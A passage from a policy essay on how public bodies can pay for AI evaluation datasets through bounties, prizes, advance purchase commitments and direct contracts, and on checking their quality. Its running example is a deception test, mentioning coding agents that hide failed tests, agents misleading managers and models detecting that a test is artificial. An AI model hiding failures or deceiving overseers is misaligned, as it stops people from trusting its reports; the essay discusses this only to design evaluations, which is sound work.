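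The smallest payments come from South Korea, whose AI safety institute is collecting scenarios with the company AIM Intelligence for a contest on agents that act when they shouldn't or fail to act when they should. AIM Intelligence's *AI Safety Benchmark* offers a bounty of $50 for each scenario it selects. That is a reasonable price for an idea, though not for a finished task with code and a scoring rule.

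### What American law allows

The America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010 gives every US federal agency a general power to hold prize competitions. The head of the agency must approve any competition that awards more than $1 million in cash, and must notify Congress before offering a prize above $50 million. These requirements would be little obstacle to an agency buying evaluation data. A bounty for each accepted task would probably qualify as a prize, since agencies can design their own types of prize.

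The agency can't announce a prize until it has the money or a written commitment for it, so that entrants don't waste time on a competition that loses its funding. The Center for AI Safety had earlier offered up to $500,000 for benchmark ideas, with support from the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. According to a commenter under the Center's *prizes for ml safety benchmark ideas*, the organisers cancelled the competition, probably because the funding had gone.

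Other parts of the act are awkward for this purpose. Only US citizens, permanent residents and companies based in the country can win cash prizes, whereas contributors to Humanity's Last Exam came from 50 countries. The government can't take any rights in an entrant's work without written consent. An agency that wants to keep its test secret should therefore put licence and confidentiality terms in the entry rules, so that entrants agree to them before writing anything.

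An agency may accept private donations for the prize, but it can't give a donor special treatment in return. If CAISI ran a contest like Gray Swan's under this law, it might struggle to justify giving the full set of attacks only to the AI companies that helped pay.

### Wasted work, missing entrants and uneven coverage

In the earlier example of a bounty for 500 deception tasks, people submitted 1,400. If each task takes 60 hours, the writers of the 900 tasks the body didn't buy worked 54,000 hours without pay. The body doesn't pay for those hours directly, but few people can write good deception tasks, and some of them would otherwise have been doing something useful. The unpaid writers may also not enter a second round.

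Reviewing designs first, as AISI did, removes most of this waste. Suppose a design takes four hours, and the body invites the best 600 of the 1,400 applicants to build their tasks, then accepts 500 and rejects 100. The 800 people rejected at the first stage lose 3,200 hours in total, and the 100 rejected at the second lose 6,400, for a total of 9,600 instead of 54,000. The body's staff have to read 1,400 designs and must again guess who can build what they describe, but they risk much less on each guess because they still pay only for finished tasks.

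Some losing entries are still useful. Palisade published the whole collection, so other researchers can use the 286 submissions that won nothing. A buyer of secret tests can't publish its entries, but it could pay a reduced price for those that almost won.

The people who can't afford to work unpaid are harder to count, since they never enter. Anyone can enter a bounty in principle, but a university researcher draws a salary while writing an entry and a freelance chemist doesn't. The AISI contest had this problem too. All but 161 of its thousands of entrants earned nothing. Even if each of the 1.8 million attempts took only half a minute, the total was 15,000 hours of work, which would have cost $750,000 at METR's minimum rate. Some entrants may have automated their attempts, which would lower the figure.

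Small early payments can let people take part who otherwise couldn't. *Competition Report* (2024) describes a contest to find hidden back doors in language models, in which the organisers gave computing grants to all five teams that asked, most of them bachelor's students. Two of the three winning teams could not have taken part without a grant. AISI's £2,000 served the same purpose, but it didn't cover the applicant's time. Paying a third of the price when the design passes, and the rest on acceptance, would let more people who need the income take part. On a £9,000 task, the buyer would lose £3,000 if the design passed but the finished work was not accepted.

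Without direction, entrants also write about whatever they know best. Humanity's Last Exam leans towards mathematics. In SafeBench, the most popular category was robustness, or how well a model withstands attack. The Center for AI Safety said afterwards that it would like more benchmarks on agents, emerging capabilities and realistic settings. A bounty for deception tasks would probably attract many tasks about coding agents that hide failed tests and very few set in care homes or tax offices, because most of the people who can build such tasks are programmers.

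A buyer can correct much of this through the price. It could pay £9,000 for each of the first 50 tasks set in software firms and £4,000 after that, and raise its offer for tasks set in care homes to £12,000 until it receives some. Gray Swan's rewards for the first success against each model and behaviour similarly gave people a reason to try whatever nobody had yet managed. Price won't help much if the people who know how a care home works can't write the code for an agent task. In that case, the buyer has to pair them with programmers or hire a firm to do the whole job.

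## The case for advance purchase commitments

Many people will risk £6,000 of unpaid work on a task in the hope of winning a bounty, but a company that has to employ a dozen experts for a year will probably want the firmer promise of an advance purchase commitment.

### The hold-up problem

Suppose a firm could build a deception test for £1.2 million, with a 60% chance that the test works. A working test would be worth £3 million to a public body. The project would therefore produce £1.8 million of value on average, which is more than it would cost, so the test is worth building.

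If nobody has agreed a price, the firm builds the test first and bargains later. By then it has already spent the £1.2 million, and handing over a copy costs almost nothing, so it would rather accept £100,000 than walk away. Even if the two sides split the £3 million equally, the firm gets £1.5 million for a test that works and nothing for one that doesn't. That averages £0.9 million, which is less than the £1.2 million cost, so a firm that expects this doesn't start.

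Economists call this the hold-up problem. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, built the first formal model of how a commitment solves it. Their vaccine maker has to decide how much factory capacity to build. If c is the cost of producing one more dose and κ is that dose's share of the cost of the factory, the firm should keep adding capacity until the last dose is worth:

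c + κ

A firm that expects to bargain after it has built the factory stops sooner, when the last dose is worth:

c + κ/β

Here β is the share of the gains that the firm wins in bargaining. If c is $1, κ is $3 and β is one half, the firm builds only for doses worth at least $7, although any dose worth more than $4 would be worth making. The smaller β is, the less the firm builds.

Hold-up depends on a dominant buyer. Many software firms would pay for a good coding test, so its owner can refuse a low offer. The few legitimate customers for a secret test of models' knowledge about nerve agents are some governments and the AI companies whose models it measures. If a government forbids the supplier to sell to those companies, the supplier may have one customer left. Hold-up should therefore be worst for the secret tests that governments most need.

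However, hold-up may not be why good tests are scarce. A public body that expects to keep buying has a reason to treat suppliers fairly, and AISI signed its largest evaluation contract for twice what it first estimated.

A direct contract also prevents hold-up, because the buyer and supplier agree on the price before the work starts. In 2020 the US government promised Pfizer $2 billion for 100 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine, payable only if regulators allowed its use. With an advance commitment, the buyer makes the same kind of promise to any supplier that can deliver, so it is most useful when the buyer knows what it wants but not who can make it.

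### Close and distant products

Kremer, Levin and Snyder distinguish technologically close products, for which most of the research is already done, from technologically distant ones, for which it isn't. The sponsor mainly wants suppliers of a close product to build enough capacity, but with a distant product it also has to get them to do the research.

In the model, an obvious design fails for close products. In this design, a sponsor's fund adds a fixed sum to the price of every dose until the money runs out. A lone supplier with a small factory will still collect the whole fund eventually, and the unspent part earns interest in the meantime. A bigger factory would only bring the money in faster, so the firm builds no more capacity than it would have without the fund. The sponsor does better by tying each firm's share of the fund to the supply the firm promises.

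The same simple fund can work for a product that is still far from completion, because the firm then cares mainly about whether the total will cover its research costs, and a large enough fund will.

Products that are far from being developed are harder to specify. A supplier might deliver something that meets the written requirements but is useless. If the sponsor can reject products on vague grounds, though, suppliers have little reason to trust its promise. For vaccines, Kremer and colleagues suggest requiring a small payment from the countries that will use them, which they call a "kill switch", because a country won't pay even a few cents for a vaccine that doesn't help. They wouldn't leave the decision to the sponsor, because once the money is committed to a fund, the sponsor and the firm could both gain by approving a useless product and splitting the fund.

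For example, 200 more virology questions of a type that already works would be a close product, while a deception test that models can't distinguish from real work is a distant one.

### The pneumococcal vaccine

In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year. A vaccine for the strains common in rich countries already existed, and vaccines for the strains in poorer countries were in late trials and close to market.

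Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, set the payment rules. A manufacturer promised to supply a number of doses every year for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. The target was 200 million doses a year, so a firm that promised 50 million was entitled to a quarter of the fund, or $375 million. The firm received this as an extra $3.50 on about the first fifth of its doses, so it earned $7 on each of those. The World Bank held the donors' money, and an independent committee decided whether a vaccine met the specification.

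GSK and Pfizer joined the scheme in 2010. By 2016, the countries it covered were receiving more than 160 million doses a year, according to Kremer, Levin and Snyder's *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). By 2020, the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. The three economists helped to design the scheme, but they acknowledge that "we lack a valid counterfactual", meaning that nobody knows when the vaccines would have arrived without the commitment.

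The best available comparison for the pneumococcal vaccine commitment is the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without a commitment. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in poorer countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than rotavirus coverage did. If it had risen as slowly as rotavirus coverage, 67 million fewer babies would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. The exact number deserves little trust because it rests on one comparison between two different diseases. But Gavi's final evaluation, which used rotavirus and two other vaccines for comparison, also concluded that the commitment had probably raised coverage.

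The evaluation found no evidence that the commitment had sped up research on new vaccines. It did find that the commitment had encouraged multi-dose vials, which lowered the cost per dose.

*Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, is more critical. It argues that the obstacle was always the price, because a vaccine had been on sale since 2000. Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the money. The Serum Institute of India, the first manufacturer from a developing country to qualify, got 5%, and only in 2020. The designers also set the price without good data on what the vaccine cost to make.

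MSF reports that supply fell short by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, delaying the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. It blames forecasts that were too low, whereas Gavi's evaluation calls the forecasts structurally optimistic. The two accounts may refer to different years. Either way, a sponsor that ties payments to a forecast also depends on the forecast being right.

Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one of the firms would probably have taken less than $3.50, but argue that offering too little was the more dangerous mistake, because children would have died if the firms had refused. In one of their calculations, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk of refusal. This argument is persuasive for a vaccine that saves lives at very low cost, but weaker for a deception test, because the buyer can raise its offer a few months later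 if nobody responds.

The vaccine scheme is good evidence that a commitment can help get a known product to more people. But many alignment tests still need to be invented, and the scheme is weak evidence that a commitment can bring about an invention.

### Frontier and carbon removal

Frontier, a group of companies that buy carbon removal, is closer to the second case. When it started in 2022, only about a dozen companies were trying to take carbon dioxide out of the air and store it permanently. Its members promised to spend about $1 billion by 2030. In June 2026, buyers including Stripe, Google and Anthropic promised another $915 million, according to Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026).

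Frontier's *Apply* page describes two kinds of purchase. Early-stage companies get $250,000 to $1.5 million upfront for carbon they will remove later. More mature companies get contracts worth $10 million to $50 million, at an agreed price per ton, and the buyers pay only when the company delivers. Most of the money goes to the second kind.

Frontier calls itself an advance market commitment, but it is a large budget that its members have announced publicly and are spending through direct contracts. It chooses its suppliers rather than promising to buy from everyone who meets its criteria, and it doesn't fix the price or the quantity beforehand.

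By October 2026, Frontier's buyers had signed contracts worth $679 million for about 1.84 million tons, or roughly $370 a ton. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, 5% of the total. Deliveries more than doubled in 2025, but many companies were late or fell short of their contracts, as Frontier (2026) told its buyers in a January letter. Some had trouble with their machines, and others were waiting for somewhere to store the gas. Under the larger contracts, buyers don't pay for the missing tons. A buyer of evaluation data could protect itself against late suppliers in the same way.

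It is hard to say how much of the industry's growth Frontier caused. There are now hundreds of companies in the field. As of its 2024 update, Frontier was the first customer for 26 of the 33 companies in its early-stage programme, but some of those 26 would have found another first customer. Microsoft has contracted for about 20 times as many tons as Frontier, according to S&P Global, without announcing any fund of this kind. Giving Green, which evaluates climate charities, recommends Frontier to businesses but isn't sure that it does as much good per dollar as the best non-profits.

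Microsoft's purchases also show the value of a signed contract. In April 2026 its staff told at least three developers that the company was shelving contracts still under negotiation, according to Bloomberg's *How Microsoft Spooked the Global Carbon Removal Market* (2026). Companies that had already signed were in a much better position. The head of an industry group told Axios that those deals would support the market for several years. Frontier's members could presumably also decide not to spend the roughly $1.1 billion they haven't yet put into contracts.

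### Proposals for AI safety

Advance commitments for AI safety are still only ideas. Under one 2026 proposal, donors would top up the price of safety tools that meet a specification, such as systems for outside audits or secure computing clusters, until AI companies' use reaches a set amount. A commenter on the forum post *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* mentions a group that was considering a commitment for AI safety "credits". Neither idea is about evaluation datasets, and it isn't clear that anyone has made a binding commitment to buy those.

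The Market Shaping Accelerator, which designs such schemes, had a list of possible commitments and prizes worth $10 billion to $12 billion in August 2026. The list included antiviral drugs, a vaccine to reduce methane from livestock and a $12 million scheme for water sensors, but nothing for AI safety. It appears in a Center for Global Development article addressed to people about to become rich from AI.

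The Accelerator's director writes in the article that only a handful of commitments have followed the pneumococcal one because they are expensive, take time to design and have few institutions to run them. The director wants a permanent "AMC bank" to hold the money and arrange independent checks. The expense needn't stop a buyer of evaluation data, since even the water sensors cost more than most datasets. Having nowhere safe to keep the money is a more serious obstacle.

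### A worked example

The figures here are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. A dataset costs £1.2 million to build and has a 60% chance of meeting the specification. If P is the promised payment, a lone supplier breaks even when:

0.6 × P = £1.2 million

So P has to be £2 million. The supplier earns £800,000 if it succeeds and loses £1.2 million if it fails.

This assumes that the supplier trusts the promise completely. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that a new minister will cancel the scheme, its chance of payment falls to 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, and it needs a promised payment of £2.5 million. AISI's retreat from a second Alignment Project round gives suppliers some reason for doubt. The pneumococcal donors dealt with this by giving the World Bank responsibility for the money. A British scheme could put the £2 million in an account from which the ministry can't withdraw it before the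 deadline.

Now suppose three suppliers each build a dataset, with independent 60% chances, and those that qualify share one pot equally. A supplier that qualifies gets:

- the whole pot if both rivals fail, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16
- half the pot if one rival qualifies, which has a probability of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48
- a third of the pot if both rivals qualify, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

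Its average share, if it qualifies, is 0.16 + 0.48/2 + 0.36/3 = 0.52. It has a 60% chance of qualifying, so on average it gets 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312 of the pot. It therefore needs a pot of £1.2 million ÷ 0.312, or about £3.85 million, to cover its costs.

| Suppliers | Pot needed | Chance that at least one qualifies | Average payment by the buyer | Average number of qualifying datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
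| 1 | £2 million | 60% | £1.2 million | 0.6 |
| 2 | £2.86 million | 84% | £2.4 million | 1.2 |
| 3 | £3.85 million | 94% | £3.6 million | 1.8 |

In every row the buyer pays an average of £2 million per qualifying dataset. The extra suppliers are good value if the buyer can use several different deception tests. A buyer that needs only one pays an extra £2.4 million on average to raise its chance of getting one from 60% to 94%. Kremer and colleagues similarly warn that, for distant products, reserving money for later entrants weakens the incentive to be first.

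The three suppliers might all fail for the same reason, as they might in an open call. If they always succeed or fail together, each gets a third of the pot 60% of the time. The pot then has to be £6 million, and the chance of getting any usable dataset is still only 60%.

The buyer could instead promise £2 million to each supplier that qualifies, up to three. The average payment is the same as with the shared pot, but the bill reaches £6 million if all three succeed, which happens 22% of the time. In return, suppliers don't have to guess how many rivals they have.

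A commitment saves money when suppliers know their own abilities better than the buyer does. Otherwise, paying one firm £1.2 million to try costs the same on average as promising £2 million for a working test, with the same 60% chance of getting one. But suppose half the possible suppliers have a 90% chance of success, half have a 30% chance, and the buyer can't tell them apart. A promise of £1.34 million is enough to attract a good supplier but much too little for a bad one. The buyer then pays £1.34 million for a working test, instead of an average of £2 million under contracts with randomly chosen firms.

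That gain depends on firms judging themselves accurately. It also depends on good firms being able to survive a loss of £1.2 million.

### One copy may be enough

A vaccine programme needs millions of doses, each of which costs money to make, whereas a dataset can be copied for almost nothing once it exists. One government may need only one copy, so paying per unit makes little sense, and much of the theory about factory capacity doesn't apply. An advance purchase commitment for a dataset is therefore a bounty backed by an enforceable promise. For large projects, this is a modest improvement on an ordinary bounty.

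An advance purchase commitment is more suitable when several governments want the same test. Britain, the United States and the EU could each put about £670,000 into a £2 million fund and each receive a copy. But they would have to agree on a specification and trust one another to keep the test secret.

Payment could also depend on use. A fund might add £18,000 each time a national testing institute runs the dataset on a new model, while the institute pays £2,000 from its own budget. A hundred runs would bring the supplier £2 million. The £2,000 would work like the payment from countries in the vaccine model, since an institute is unlikely to spend money and staff time on a test it learns nothing from. The fund would need to limit payments to one per model and institute, or a supplier might encourage pointless reruns.

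New questions are the closest equivalent in this field to vaccine doses, because supplying them requires capacity. For a test that needs 400 fresh tasks a year for five years, a supplier has to keep experts on staff. The buyer could therefore apply the vaccine rule directly. A firm that promised 100 tasks a year would get a quarter of the fund, paid as a supplement on its first tasks, when it is paying to hire and train people. A smaller firm could promise 20. This is probably the best use of an advance commitment for evaluation data, but it works only for a kind of test that has already proved useful.

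### Specifications that go out of date

The pneumococcal scheme let manufacturers offer doses up to five years before they began supplying them. A specification for an AI test would be outdated sooner than that. If a body promises in 2027 to buy tasks that the leading models fail, even a supplier that starts work immediately may deliver tasks in 2029 that every new model passes. The body must still pay for them if they meet the 2027 wording.

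The Belfer Center's *Using Advance Market Commitments for Public Purpose Technology Development* considers this problem for quantum computers. It suggests that a government commit a total sum of money and let an industry-wide body, with government involvement, revise the specification as the technology advances. For AI tests, the companies being evaluated shouldn't be the ones revising the specification. Revisions also bring back the hold-up problem, since a buyer that can change the requirements after a supplier has spent £1 million can use that power to get a lower price.

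One solution is to define the requirement relative to the models available at delivery, for example that at least two of the five leading models fail a third of the tasks. Suppliers then know the rule from the start, although they have to guess how good the models will be. Another solution is to let an independent committee revise the specification every six months and give suppliers that have already registered a year to deliver under the old one. The buyer would get some outdated tasks, but it would know the most it could lose.

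The Belfer Center brief also argues that commitments work best when the buyer understands the technical milestones and several suppliers compete. Chemistry and biology tests meet the first condition reasonably well but have few suppliers. A deception test would probably attract more suppliers, but nobody can yet describe its milestones very well.

### Paying for tests that last

A buyer can also hold back part of the price until it sees how useful the dataset remains. Gavi's scheme for vaccines made in Africa pays one sum when the World Health Organization approves a vaccine and a further amount for each dose delivered (Gavi, 2025). For an evaluation dataset, the first payment could come on acceptance and the second a year later, if the dataset still distinguishes between the leading models.

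Take the £1.2 million dataset again, and suppose that a dataset which qualifies has a 50% chance of still being useful after a year. If A is the payment on acceptance and L is the later one, the supplier breaks even when:

0.6 × (A + 0.5 × L) = £1.2 million

If A is £1.2 million, L has to be £1.6 million. The buyer would then pay £2.8 million in total, more than the £2 million single payment, but only if the test lasts.

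The supplier now has a reason to make the dataset last. Suppose another £200,000 spent on harder tasks would raise its chance of lasting a year from 50% to 80%. The supplier's average income would rise by 0.6 × 0.3 × £1.6 million, or £288,000, so the extra work would be worth doing. With a single payment on acceptance, the supplier would gain nothing from that work. The later payment also gives the supplier a reason to keep the tasks secret, because a leak could cost it £1.6 million.

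The supplier doesn't control how fast AI improves, though, and one unexpectedly good model could eliminate the second payment. To keep small suppliers interested, the buyer might guarantee half of L and make only the rest depend on the test's condition. Someone also has to check that the test is separating models for the right reason. A test with ambiguous questions or wrong answers, like many of those in *BenchBench*, could look hard for years.

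For alignment tests, the second payment should not depend on whether the test separates the leading models. If every company trained its models to stop deceiving people, a good deception test would give them all the same excellent score, and the supplier would lose the payment. The buyer could instead keep a few models that researchers have trained to deceive, hide them from the supplier, and make the second payment if the test still detects them. It would have to build new ones each year from recent models, since a test that detects last year's deceptive models may miss a more capable one.

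## Whether a buyer can specify and check quality

Prizes, bounties and advance purchase commitments pay for results, so they work only if someone can judge the results when payment is due. A buyer that can't tell a good dataset from a bad one will pay for both, and will mostly get bad ones because they are cheaper to make. Direct contracts and open calls can avoid this problem because the buyer can pay for people's time and check who the experts are, how long they spend and whether they label items separately.

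Some kinds of data are harder to judge than others. A physics question has an answer that another physicist can check. Deciding whether an AI agent deceived its manager takes expert judgement, and good experts sometimes disagree. Whether a chatbot should be blunt or gentle is partly a matter of taste, and two people who disagree may both be right.

### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 16 of which had a stored answer that was wrong or made no physical sense. The exam should be an easy case, because Phan and colleagues promised that every question had an unambiguous answer that was easy to verify, and it had a $500,000 prize pool and two rounds of review.

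*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 public questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its explanation, and AI models attempted the question repeatedly. In-house experts then decided whether to keep it. The review accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

This doesn't mean that three-quarters of the exam was wrong. Some corrections changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores, and the reviewers lacked the expertise to settle many of the uncertain questions. The models' scores allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, and 10 points on the whole text-only exam. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions made up about 26% of the exam. The same calculation for the other six models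 in the results table gives 24% to 29%.

Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes one of those models, but the corrections raised every company's score by a similar amount. They also cite an earlier audit by FutureHouse, the organisation that AISI hired to test biology models. FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong.

Correcting the errors broke one tie but otherwise left the ranking of the seven models unchanged. But it raised GPT-5.2's score from 33% to 43%, and a government that wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous needs the score, not just the ranking.

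The exam's filter probably made the problem worse. Only questions that leading models failed went to the reviewers, and a model will nearly always fail a question whose stored answer is wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 submissions (3,500 questions) had wrong answers, almost all of those would have passed the filter and made up about 27% of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers. The 5% is a guess, but the same effect would occur with any bounty for questions that models can't answer. A buyer that sets a difficulty requirement should expect a much higher error rate among the accepted items than among the submissions.

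The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since released a refined version called HLE-Diamond. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, they cleaned the original questions with help from research communities and ended up with 1,000, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis gives no error rate for the new set, so it's unclear how much cleaner it is. A public buyer paying for each of the original 2,500 questions would have wanted them cleaned before it paid.

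### An acceptance test

A buyer can detect an error rate as high as the exam's with a fairly small sample. Suppose it picks 100 items at random, has experts work out the answers afresh, and accepts the dataset if at most 4 of the stored answers are wrong. If p is the true share of wrong answers in a large dataset, the chance of finding exactly k wrong answers is:

C(100, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of 100. Summing the results for k = 0 to 4 gives the chance that the dataset passes. The last column of the table shows a bigger test, which checks 200 items and allows at most 10 wrong.

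| True share of wrong answers | Passes with 100 items, at most 4 wrong | Passes with 200 items, at most 10 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |
| 3% | 82% | 96% |
| 5% | 44% | 58% |
| 10% | 2% | 1% |

The smaller test almost always catches a bad dataset, but it also rejects a decent dataset, one with 3% errors, about one time in five. If an expert takes two hours per item at £100 an hour, the smaller test costs £20,000 and the bigger one £40,000. For a £4.5 million dataset, the extra £20,000 is well worth paying, because suppliers who fear an unlucky rejection will raise their prices.

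The experts who check the dataset also make mistakes. If they misjudge 3% of the items, a dataset with 3% errors will appear to have nearly 6%, and its chance of passing the smaller test falls from 82% to 30%. The supplier should therefore be able to challenge any item marked wrong, and a third expert should decide.

A buyer can learn little about small parts of a dataset from a random sample of the whole. If only 10 of 500 deception tasks take place in care homes, a sample of 100 will contain about two of them, and all 10 could be faulty without the buyer noticing. The buyer should draw a separate sample from each part that matters.

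The buyer can also check the items most likely to contain errors. Before using a set of 73 multiple-choice statistics questions, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) rechecked every question that at most one AI model had answered correctly, and found two wrong answer keys. Adding this check to a random sample takes little extra work, but it misses wrong keys that match a mistake most models make. The buyer also shouldn't use the results to estimate the overall error rate, since it chose the items because they looked suspicious.

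An audit can find only the faults its reviewers check for. In *MisleadQA* (2026), two people checked each of 150 items from a test of how misleading text affects AI models, and 149 passed. But the reviewers assumed the underlying facts were correct and checked only whether the text followed the intended design. A supplier could honestly report a 99% pass rate from an audit like this even if many of the facts were wrong.

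The most serious fault a test can have is measuring the wrong thing, and no sample of answers will reveal that. All 500 deception tasks could have sensible scoring rules and still fail to measure deception if the models treat the office as fiction. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 tests of language models. More than half of the tests used a disputed definition of what they measured or gave no definition, and nearly half gave no argument or evidence that they measured it.

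Testing institutes from ten governments agree that evaluators should state what they are testing for before they build anything, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. A buyer can require this in the contract. For example, a supplier of 500 tasks that test for deception in a simulated office would first define deception in writing and list observations that would show the test had failed, such as models mentioning in their reasoning that the office isn't real. It would then run 20 trial tasks and read the full records before writing the other 480.

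### How far experts agree

For data that rests on expert judgement, the usual check is whether other experts agree. Raw agreement can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. If two experts each label 90% of reports as honest and do so at random, they will still agree 82% of the time. A measure called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If these experts agree on 91% of the reports, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

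Narrow questions can produce very high agreement. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) tests how AI systems that control physical machines respond to hazards. Two experts separately marked points such as whether an answer identified the source of the risk and chose a suitable next action, and their kappa was at least 0.97 on every point. A buyer of deception tasks could similarly ask whether the agent's report mentioned the failed test and whether it stated a false figure. Those questions are much easier to answer than "Was the report deceptive?", but they will miss a report that is accurate in every detail but still misleads the manager.

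Some judgements don't break down into narrow questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested whether AI models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. A model that could do this might take over some of the work of choosing research projects.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for 45 research questions. They hired ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience and assigned four of them to each question. Each researcher first scored the proposals alone, from 1 to 5, and said how confident they were. The four then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

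Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal out of a pair only 53% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Afterwards, the figure was 68% for judgements in which the researcher was highly confident. This compares researchers from different discussion pairs, so it doesn't simply show that people gave in to their discussion partners.

Discussion alone doesn't seem to have helped, though, since agreement across all judgements was 49% afterwards. The improvement came from combining discussion with confidence, and only 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion were made with strong confidence. A buyer that wants labels of this quality may have to pay for about five labels for each one it keeps.

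To build the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements between two proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time, based on scores from researchers who hadn't discussed those proposals with the person who set the answer. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

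The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, and most of the others did no better than chance. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. The sample is large enough to show that Fable 5 did worse than the researchers, but too small to rank the models. Bringing the margin down to three points would take more than 1,000 pairs.

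The labels were fairly cheap. Each researcher spent two and a half hours scoring and discussing every five questions, or 90 hours in all, about an hour for each of the 92 pairs. At £100 an hour, that would cost £9,000. But the researchers had only about six minutes to score each proposal on their own. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. That is a fair concern, and more time might have raised agreement.

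Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and had an AI model classify the reasons for disagreement. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. A buyer can fix both by paying for more time and better instructions. But 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems will behave, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and ease. Better instructions won't remove these disagreements, because they are about questions that are still open in the field.

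### What to demand when experts disagree

The acceptance test described earlier for the 500 deception tasks required outside experts to agree with the scoring on nine out of ten sampled tasks. If experts agree with one another only 77% of the time, that rule is far too strict. Supplier labels as good as any expert's would pass only 29% of the time if one outside expert checked ten tasks, and less than 2% of the time if the expert checked 50 tasks against the same 90% standard.

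A fairer rule bases the pass mark for the supplier's labels on how often outside experts agree with each other. If two experts agree on 77% of the sample, the buyer could accept labels that match theirs at least 72% of the time. The buyer should choose the experts itself, because a supplier can raise agreement by hiring people who all trained in the same laboratory.

The outside experts must also work without seeing the supplier's answers. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests whether AI can pick the better of two courses of action in a long task. It reports that human reviewers supported its labels in 170 of 172 judgements, but the reviewers already knew how each course of action had turned out. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that an expert could have known the answer beforehand.

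The specification also has to define agreement. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) proposes using at least three experts and setting aside items with less than 60% agreement. If agreement means the share of experts in the majority, three experts choosing between two options always reach at least 67%, so the rule removes nothing. If it means the share of pairs of experts who agree, a two-to-one split scores 33%, so the rule removes the item.

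A test with one right answer per item can reasonably leave out disputed items, but the buyer should still receive them, with each expert's label. In a deception test, the disputed items may be the half-truths that matter most. The buyer could score a model on the agreed items and use the disputed ones to study what each expert counts as deception.

A buyer can also reuse judgements that experts have already made. *SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests whether AI can recognise good research ideas, takes its labels from the scores reviewers gave papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. This saves expert time, but the reviewers saw the finished paper, while the AI sees only the proposal. The project therefore plans to compare the labels with those of experts who see only the proposal.

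All this favours paying for experts' hours over paying for each label that passes. A supplier that earns more when experts agree has a reason to leave out hard cases and to let the experts confer before they give their first scores. In its 2024 bounty, UK AISI took a middle course by basing payment on both the necessary development time and its judging criteria, and it offered more for exceptional work. This discretion lets a buyer reward quality it can't define in advance, but suppliers have to trust the buyer to judge fairly.

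### Preferences on which people differ

When people's tastes differ, disagreement isn't an error, and averaging it away can do harm. Suppose 900 people from a country's majority and 100 from a minority compare two answers to a question about caring for elderly parents. If 60% of the majority prefer answer A and 90% of the minority prefer answer B, A wins overall with 55%. A dataset that stores only the winner will record A as the better answer, even though most of the minority prefer B. Asking 10,000 people in the same proportions would give the same result.

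Branford and Kraft cite experiments showing that when a test has few items from some area, an average score can hide a model's weakness there. They expect the same to happen with groups of people, which seems right. The solution is to store each person's choice with the relevant facts about them and report results for each group.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples meant to represent the British and American populations. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, often about controversial subjects, and rated the replies. Each rating links to a profile of the person who gave it, so a researcher can check whether a result depends on who took part. The models are now obsolete, but a buyer could still copy the design.

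In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the replies of 21 leading models. If both answers in a comparison take the same point of view, a person who holds another can't express it by choosing between them. Zhang and colleagues therefore prompted models to produce deliberately different answers, and collected a dataset of almost 200,000 comparisons.

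Before asking people which answers they prefer, the buyer should separate questions of preference from questions of fact. In the earlier example of a letter from the tax office, the warmer answer gave the wrong deadline. Someone may prefer that answer, but their preference doesn't make the deadline correct, so a tax expert should check it separately.

The table gives an example specification for a British dataset on how chatbots should handle sensitive personal questions. The figures are also examples.

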